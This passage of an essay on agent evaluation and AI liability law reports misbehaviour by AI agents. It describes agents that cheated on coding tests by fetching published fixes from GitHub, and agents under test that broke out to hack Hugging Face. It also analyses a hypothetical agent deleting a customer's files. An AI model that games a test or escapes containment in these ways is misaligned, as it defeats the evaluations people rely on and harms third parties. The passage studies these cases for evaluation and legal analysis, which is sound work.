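| Multi-agent | The model answers, criticises its answer and may revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question, answers the pieces separately and combines them | 68.6% |

The first two scaffolds made almost no difference on average. Map-reduce lowered safety by 7.3 points, perhaps because most questions were multiple-choice and the answer options usually got lost when the model split the questions up. Gringras tested the effect of format separately and found that switching the same items between multiple-choice and open-ended questions moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats also needed different scoring methods. The drop may therefore reflect damaged test questions more than a less safe agent, though a company that runs map-reduce in its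 product would damage its customers' questions in the same way.

The averages again hide opposite effects on the sycophancy questions, where map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. In its January 2026 request on agent security, NIST asked how much a safeguard's effectiveness could vary with the model and the scaffold. Gringras's result suggests that a safeguard that works for one model may make another worse, and that evaluators have to test each combination of model and scaffold.

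This study is seriously limited as evidence about agents because it measured only the models' answers. Even in ReAct, three quarters of the answers for which Gringras had records involved no tool call. A model that avoids flattering users might still make mistakes when it acts, such as paying the same refund five times.

ShellBench is closer to real conduct. More than half of its grading criteria (381 of 721) concern safety. In the clinic task, for instance, the agent can use a private calendar entry to choose an appointment, but it fails if it mentions the entry in its reply. Koc and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold had little effect on safety either.

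That finding covers five popular products with their default tools, and a scaffold designed for safety could do much better. In Li's experiments, for example, commercial scaffolds barely differed, but idempotency keys nearly eliminated duplicates. Gringras also cites two studies in which scaffolds had large effects. Rosser and Foerster used automated search to improve the safety of multi-agent scaffolds by 79.4%. Yin and colleagues tested agents on 750 tasks in simulated physical settings and found that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

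An agent's permissions can matter more than its model or scaffold. In Liu and Han's first coding tests, the agents had web access, and in 71% of the attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub instead of working one out. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off every connection except the one to the model, which made this cheating impossible without changing the models or scaffolds.

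### Which test answers which question

Benchmarks rank complete systems, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold, more reliably than they rank the underlying models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks and gave each type of ranking a reliability score, where 1 would mean that chance and test conditions had no influence. Rankings of complete systems scored between 0.935 and 0.994, and rankings of models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. The figures for models are rough, because most of the benchmarks analysed in detail had only two or three scaffolds, but the gap is large.

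Adding more tasks does not close it. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

*V*<sub>M</sub> / (*V*<sub>M</sub> + *V*<sub>MS</sub>/*n*)

where *V*<sub>M</sub> is the variance between models, *V*<sub>MS</sub> the variance due to interactions between model and scaffold, and *n* the number of scaffolds. If *V*<sub>M</sub> is 4 and *V*<sub>MS</sub> is 2, testing in one scaffold can never give a reliability above 0.67, even with a million tasks. Four scaffolds raise the ceiling to 0.89. Across the benchmarks they studied, Hardy and colleagues estimate that infinitely many similar tasks would improve the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10.

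An evaluator therefore has to decide what the result is for. Measuring what someone could do with a model requires strong elicitation, which means serious effort to bring out what the model can do through prompts, tools and scaffolds. The result is a lower bound, so a low score is reassuring only if the elicitation was strong. In the worked example, an evaluator who tested model B only in scaffold S would report 50%, but a criminal with scaffold T would get 80%.

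Strong elicitation can mislead when the question is how a particular agent will treat customers. The airline should test the refund agent with the scaffold, tools, cap and instructions it actually uses, because a score of 80% in someone else's scaffold is weak evidence of how that agent will behave.

| What evaluators test | What the result supports | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model in several strong scaffolds | A minimum estimate of what someone could do with it | How any given product behaves |
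| Several models in one standard scaffold | Which model does best in that scaffold | Whether the order holds in another |
| An agent as its builder ships it | How the product behaves with its default settings | The effect of the airline's cap and instructions |
| The deployed system | How this agent behaves now | How it will behave after a new model or new settings |

Both Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues advise choosing a scaffold to suit the purpose of the evaluation. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for assessing the limits of what AI can do. Gundlach and colleagues would fix the scaffold as the one people will actually use when predicting ordinary performance, and take the best of several when looking for the maximum.

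Reporting the best score among several scaffolds tends to overstate performance, because the top score is partly luck. Suppose five scaffolds each have a true success rate of 45%. On 100 tasks, chance alone will move each score by about 5 points, and the highest of the five scores will average about 51%. The usual remedy is to choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and score it on another, as *Harness-Bench* does when it estimates the gain from choosing a scaffold for each model.

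A benchmark can also overstate how useful a product is. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. METR does not treat this as a limit on the models' ability, because the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. The same agents might have satisfied the maintainers more often if a reviewer had given them feedback.

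### Official guidance and disclosure

NIST and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have different aims for testing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models on benchmarks. NIST wants evaluations to be valid, transparent and reproducible. The Code addresses systemic risk, so it calls for tests with realistic scaffolding.

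These aims can conflict. Results from a plain public scaffold are the easiest to reproduce, because anyone can download it and repeat the test. But the scaffold that gets the best performance from a model, or that most customers will use, may be a company secret. A developer whose model scored 50% in public scaffold S and 80% in private scaffold T could publish the 50% figure as reproducible science. If customers were going to use T, however, the 80% figure would be the relevant one for a risk assessment under the Code. The sensible course is to publish both figures and describe T as fully as security allows.

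NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, wrote a best-practice document for outside evaluators, which builds on AI 800-2 and adds more specific guidance on elicitation. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers pointed NIST to their findings on the reliability of agents.

Buyers of agents can often read the model developer's tests but nothing comparable about the agent. Staufer and colleagues record evaluation and safety as separate categories for each of the 30 products in their index, and find that most developers publish little about either. The model developer's tests may be good evidence of what the model could do when used skillfully, but in the airline's case they don't cover the scaffold that wrote "error" into the prompt or the missing cap.

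*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes that evaluators publish a "Harness Card" with each result and, where they can, report how much of the variation comes from the scaffold. It does so partly because it considers the scaffold "the binding constraint" on how well agents perform long tasks. Liu and Han's reruns do not support this claim for bug fixes, but most of those take an engineer less than an hour, and results may differ for work lasting days. The case for disclosure does not depend on the claim, because GPT-6 Astra's score on ShellBench varies by almost ten points depending on the scaffold, and a reader who sees only the model's name cannot tell which score to expect.

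## Liability when a part of an agent fails

An evaluator can rerun an agent with a different model or scaffold to see which change prevents a failure. People harmed by an agent can rarely do this because the companies hold the parts and the logs. Product liability law eases this problem by letting victims claim against a manufacturer for a defect in any part of its product, even if the manufacturer took care.

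The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, extends this rule to software. It applies to products that companies place on the EU market after December 9, 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Member states have until that date to pass national laws implementing it, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on December 4 that Austria's parliament had not yet received a government bill. A directive alone creates no duties between private parties, so Austrian customers may have to wait for the national law.

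Januschewsky argues that the new rules matter more to small software firms than the AI Act does. That is plausible for the company that built the refund agent, which has few duties under the AI Act.

### Software, components and control

Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on a supplier's servers. A "manufacturer" is anyone who develops a product, has one made or puts their own name on it. This includes providers of AI systems (recital 13).

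The recital does not mention models, but a model in an agent should count as a component, which the Directive defines as any item or related service integrated into a product or connected with it. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. A model that runs on its developer's servers is such a service, since the refund agent cannot work without it. A developer that supplies only weights might argue that they are mere information, which the Directive excludes along with e-books and "the mere source code of software". The argument is weak, because a component can be intangible and the weights determine what the agent does.

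The manufacturer of the whole product is liable for a defective component if the component was within its control, meaning that the manufacturer added it or agreed to someone else adding it. Merely making a connection possible or recommending a brand does not count as agreement. A builder that ships its agent with a particular model is therefore liable for that model's defects. If the builder sells an agent that can run on any model and the airline picks one, the builder may not be liable for the model's defects.

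### Which losses count

The airline cannot recover its €1,600 under the Directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Purely financial loss does not count, so a human customer whom the agent underpaid could not claim either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same point to JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses its AI agent causes.

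Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves trigger liability under the Directive either. An applicant whom the hiring agent ranked too low, or a customer whose passport number the refund agent disclosed, would have to claim under other laws, which the Directive leaves in place.

Financial losses count if they result from damage that the Directive covers. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of receipts that a customer needed for a €400 insurance claim. The customer could probably recover the €400, because the agent caused the loss by destroying private data.

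### An agent that deletes a customer's files

Suppose the airline offers an assistant that searches customers' online storage for travel receipts. One company supplies the model, another builds the scaffold and sells the agent, and the airline sets the permissions. A customer asks for a hotel receipt, and the assistant deletes a folder of family photographs, which cost €600 to recover.

The Directive covers this loss, but would not if the customer had a free backup. Files that the customer also used for work would not count, even if the use was mostly private. By contrast, the Directive excludes physical property only if it was used exclusively for work.

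| Where the fault lies | What happened | Who answers under the Directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The model requested deletion of the folder to make room for a download | The builder and the model's developer |
| Scaffold | The model requested deletion of one temporary file, but the scaffold cut off the end of its name and deleted the folder | The builder |
| Permissions | The model made a rare error, and the airline had allowed the assistant to delete files when it only needed to read them | The builder, if the agent was unsafe as sold |

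The airline is also liable in all three cases if it presents the assistant as its own product, because putting its name on the product makes it a manufacturer.

If the model is defective, the customer can collect the full €600 from either the builder or the developer. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the builder's product. For example, the builder might have given the model a standing instruction to free up space whenever a download failed. The builder would still owe the €600, so the customer does not need to know whether the model or the instruction caused the deletion.

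A fault in the scaffold is simpler, since the model's developer supplied a sound component. But the scaffold's builder may be a small firm, and the Directive lets a manufacturer waive by contract its right to recover compensation from a small software maker whose software it uses. If the airline is a manufacturer and agreed to such a waiver, it pays the customer and bears the loss.

Liability is hardest to assign when the fault is in the permissions. An excessive permission leads to a deletion only when the model or the scaffold makes a mistake, and every model makes some. The customer could argue that an agent with no confirmation step before a deletion is unsafe as sold, because the builder should have foreseen that some businesses would grant too much access. If a court agreed, the airline's carelessness would not reduce what the builder owed the customer.

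But if the builder had switched deletion off by default and required a confirmation, and the airline had changed both settings, the agent would probably have been safe as sold. If the assistant also carried only the builder's name, the customer would have no claim under the Directive and have to sue the airline for breach of contract or negligence under national law. The Directive therefore protects customers least when the fault lies in how a business has set up the deployed system.

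### Open-source parts

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If volunteers had published the assistant's model for anyone to use, only the builder would be liable for the model's defects, and the customer could still get compensation from the builder.

It is less clear how the exception applies to a company that gives away its model's weights. Giving a product away can still be a commercial activity, and a company might publish weights to attract customers to a paid service. Recital 14 also describes open-source software as software that anyone may run, change and redistribute, and whose source code is openly shared. Weights are not source code in the usual sense, and a licence that forbids some uses would not give everyone those freedoms.

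### Changes after release

A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. This wording avoids most of the dispute over whether an agent with fixed weights can learn, because a new tool is a new feature even if no part of the agent has learned anything. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

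Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after release. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, and a product stays within their control for as long as they can supply updates. Suppose the assistant's stored notes gradually lead it to delete folders it has already searched. The builder could not blame notes stored after release if it could still update the agent, or blame a new version of the model that it had agreed to use.

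The Directive also has its own rule on substantial modification. If product safety law sets a threshold, that threshold applies. If there is none, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. A business that makes such a change outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies the product becomes a manufacturer. The airline probably would not become one by switching on deletion, because the builder put that setting in the menu and so must have foreseen its use.

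Under Recital 40, an AI system's continuous learning can be a substantial modification. The modified system then counts as a new product, which restarts the ten-year period for claims. The new rules could also reach some agents released before those rules applied. If a builder released an agent in November 2026 and its learning substantially changed it in 2027, a customer could argue that the new rules cover the changed agent. The AI Act treats older high-risk systems in nearly the opposite way, and may let an agent change gradually for years before the high-risk duties apply.

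### Help with proof

The customer must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Once the customer has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the record of the assistant's tool requests. The court must presume a defect if any of the following is true:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
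- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

An assistant that deletes photographs when someone asks for a receipt has fairly obviously malfunctioned. If the case is less clear and technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the customer need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Under Recital 48, claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to qualify for this lower standard of proof. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

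The presumptions help people who claim compensation for damage. If the builder pays the €600 and tries to recover it from the model's developer, national law applies and may not give the builder similar help. The builder would then have to prove that the model was at fault, which is difficult when an error depends on both the model and the scaffold. Manufacturers can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product, although member states may remove this defence for some products.

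### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The proposal based liability on fault. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, criticised this approach because victims of general-purpose AI would struggle to find the evidence they needed. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive, such as the airline's, therefore depend on contracts and each country's ordinary law.

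The European Parliament debated the gap in October 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets out what companies must do before and during use, and a fine paid to a regulator does not compensate a person who has lost photographs.

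### Negligence and product liability in the United States

An American customer could sue for negligence, which requires a careless act that caused the harm. The airline could be liable for its choice of permissions, even if every product it used was sound. The builder or the model's developer could also be liable, but the customer has to show what each did wrong.

Product liability is stricter for some defects than for others. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the seller is liable no matter how careful it was. For a design defect, the customer usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to proving carelessness. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would settle this by applying product liability to AI systems, according to a summary from the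 Senate Judiciary Committee.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI agents need targeted changes to tort law, not a new system, because they resemble traditional products in most respects. One proposed change is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Under that change, if mislabelled examples had taught the assistant's model that deleting folders was a good way to free up space, the customer would not have to describe a better design.

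This would help victims, but models don't fit the category of manufacturing defects well. A typical manufacturing defect affects one bottle in a batch, while every copy of a model has the same weights. A court would also need a standard for "inadequate", and the parties would probably argue over how the data compares with what a careful developer would have used. That would bring back much of the dispute over design.

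Herbosch also compares the problem of causation to medical malpractice, where a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment. Suppose a careless model wrongly deletes folders in a fraction *p* of tasks, and a careful one would do so in a smaller fraction *q*. If care would only have prevented deletions and caused no new ones, the share of deletions due to carelessness is

(*p* − *q*) / *p*

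If *p* is 3 in 10,000 and *q* is 1 in 10,000, care would have prevented two thirds of the deletions, so each victim can show that carelessness was more likely than not the cause. If *q* is 2 in 10,000, care would have prevented a third of the deletions, but every victim loses under the usual standard. Some American courts compensate patients in part for a lost chance of recovery, and a similar rule here would award each victim a third of their loss.

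None of this would help the airline much, because American tort law generally leaves purely financial losses between businesses to their contracts. The airline's claim for the €1,600 would depend mainly on what its suppliers had promised.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

A draft bill in the US Congress would base liability on the model's conduct. Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act in November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the discussion draft that followed would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

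A rule in those terms treats the model as the thing that acts, so its main difficulty is how to handle the rest of the agent. In the scaffold version of the deleted photographs, the model requested the deletion of one temporary file, and it would be odd to call the loss of the folder the model's action. In the permissions version, the model did request the deletion, and its developer might have to pay for the loss even though the airline granted the permission that allowed it. "Unintended" is also ambiguous. The developer did not intend the deletion, but it also did not intend, or even know about, most of what its model does for the airline. The final text should therefore specify whose intention matters and whether a developer can recover money from a careless business.

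Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). California's AB 316 does less, since it only stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy.

### Strict liability or fault

The EU's new rule still requires a defect, although people often call it strict liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill for American states that goes further. Developers of frontier models would pay for catastrophic harm without proof of negligence, defect or "absence of human control", so a court would not have to decide how autonomous the agent was.

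| Rule | Must the victim prove carelessness? | Must the victim prove a defect? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American negligence | Yes | No |
| American product liability, manufacturing defect | No | Yes |
| American product liability, design defect | Often something close to it | Yes |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | Yes, with help from presumptions |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | No | No, but the harm must be catastrophic |

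Strict liability and fault rules can lead a builder to take the same obvious precautions. Suppose a confirmation step would cost the builder €2,000 a year and reduce wrongful deletions from 20 to 2 a year, at €600 each. Annual losses would fall from €12,000 to €1,200. A well-informed builder would add the step under either rule, because it costs less than the €10,800 it saves. The remaining €1,200 falls on the builder under strict liability and on the customers under a fault rule.

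Advocates of strict liability reply that courts are not well informed. The Future of Life Institute points to the gap in knowledge between developers and everyone else, which makes it hard for a victim to show that a precaution was missing. A developer under a fault rule might therefore skip precautions that nobody outside the company could have thought of, while strict liability gives it a reason to look for them because it must pay for the harm regardless of fault.

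Herbosch's analysis suggests an opposing argument, because it identifies benefits to outsiders as one way AI can differ from ordinary products. Suppose each use of a medical agent earns its developer €10, gives other people benefits worth €30, and causes an average of €20 of harm even with every reasonable precaution. Society has a net gain of €20 from each use. Under strict liability, the developer loses €10 on each use and withdraws the agent. Under a fault rule, the developer keeps the agent on the market, but harmed patients get no compensation. A public compensation fund could avoid both results, though taxpayers or the industry would have to finance it.

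Better records would make a fault rule more effective. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes that developers of frontier models keep comprehensive documentation, and draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that openness reduces the legal exposure of responsible companies. Irresponsible companies would have a reason to avoid openness, so the documentation would probably have to be compulsory.

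For everyday losses such as the photographs, a defect-based rule with generous presumptions seems a reasonable compromise. The case for dropping the defect requirement is stronger when the possible harm is enormous and outsiders cannot judge the precautions, which is the situation the Future of Life Institute's bill addresses.

### Control or ease of identification

Holding the party with the most control liable gives that party a reason to prevent the harm. But which party that is varies from case to case. The model's developer was in the best position to prevent the first version of the deletion, the builder the second, and the airline the third. A victim would have to find out what went wrong before knowing whom to sue.

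The airline is much easier to identify, because its name is on the assistant. If it always had to pay first, it would have a reason to choose reliable suppliers and demand good contracts. But to do this, it would need to be able to judge the suppliers, and most agent developers publish little about their testing.

Under the Directive, the victim first claims from a manufacturer that is easy to find, which can then pursue the company at fault. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many model developers are, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If no liable company in the EU can be found, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. No contract can limit the victim's rights.

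Contracts can still shift the final cost between the companies. A large model developer might require every builder to cover its losses, so the companies with the most control would pay least. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute addresses this. It would make a frontier developer the manufacturer of its model unless someone else had substantially altered the model. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also let victims claim the full amount from any liable company in the supply chain, base each company's final share on its contribution to the harm, and void contracts that offload a frontier developer's liability. This would match cost with control better, but courts would still need evidence of which part failed when dividing the cost between the companies.

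### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI supplied the model, the scaffold and the test environment, so it was in control whichever of them failed, and it had publicly identified itself.

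Even if the Product Liability Directive had already applied, it would not have helped Hugging Face, because it compensates only natural persons and Hugging Face is a company. OpenAI could also have argued that it had neither placed the agents on the market nor put them into service. That argument might defeat even a claim by a private individual whose files the agents had destroyed, which is why van Sparrentak's proposal to cover testing matters. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the European Parliament member Brando Benifei also discusses the gaps left by the withdrawn AI Liability Directive.

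American product liability is similarly limited, because it generally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product. Negligence fits the incident better. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care in containing its test. It would not need to prove which part failed if every plausible explanation involved carelessness by OpenAI. Hugging Face would still have to show carelessness and a kind of loss that the law compensates.

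The SAFE AI Act's rule seems to fit the incident exactly, because the agents took unintended actions against a third party. According to Stanciuc, Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would apply only if the harm were catastrophic.

The result would be less clear if company A had developed the model, company B had built the scaffold, and company C, a small testing firm, had run the agent in an environment that turned out not to be isolated. Company A might not have known about the test. In a negligence case, each company could blame the other two, and each would hold only part of the evidence.

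Suppose the victim loses $1 million and a court puts 20% of the fault on company A, 10% on company B and 70% on company C, which has only $100,000. If each company owes only its own share, the victim collects $200,000 from A, $100,000 from B and $100,000 from C, and bears the remaining $600,000. If the law lets the victim collect the full amount from any of them, A and B have to cover the $600,000 that C can't pay.

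A rule that made only the model's developer liable would be simpler for the victim, who could claim the whole $1 million from A. But C had the most control over the test. It would have little reason to improve the test's isolation unless A could recover the money from C or refuse to let C test A's models. A could require testers to carry insurance before giving them access. That would not work if A had published the model's weights, because C could then run the test without asking A.
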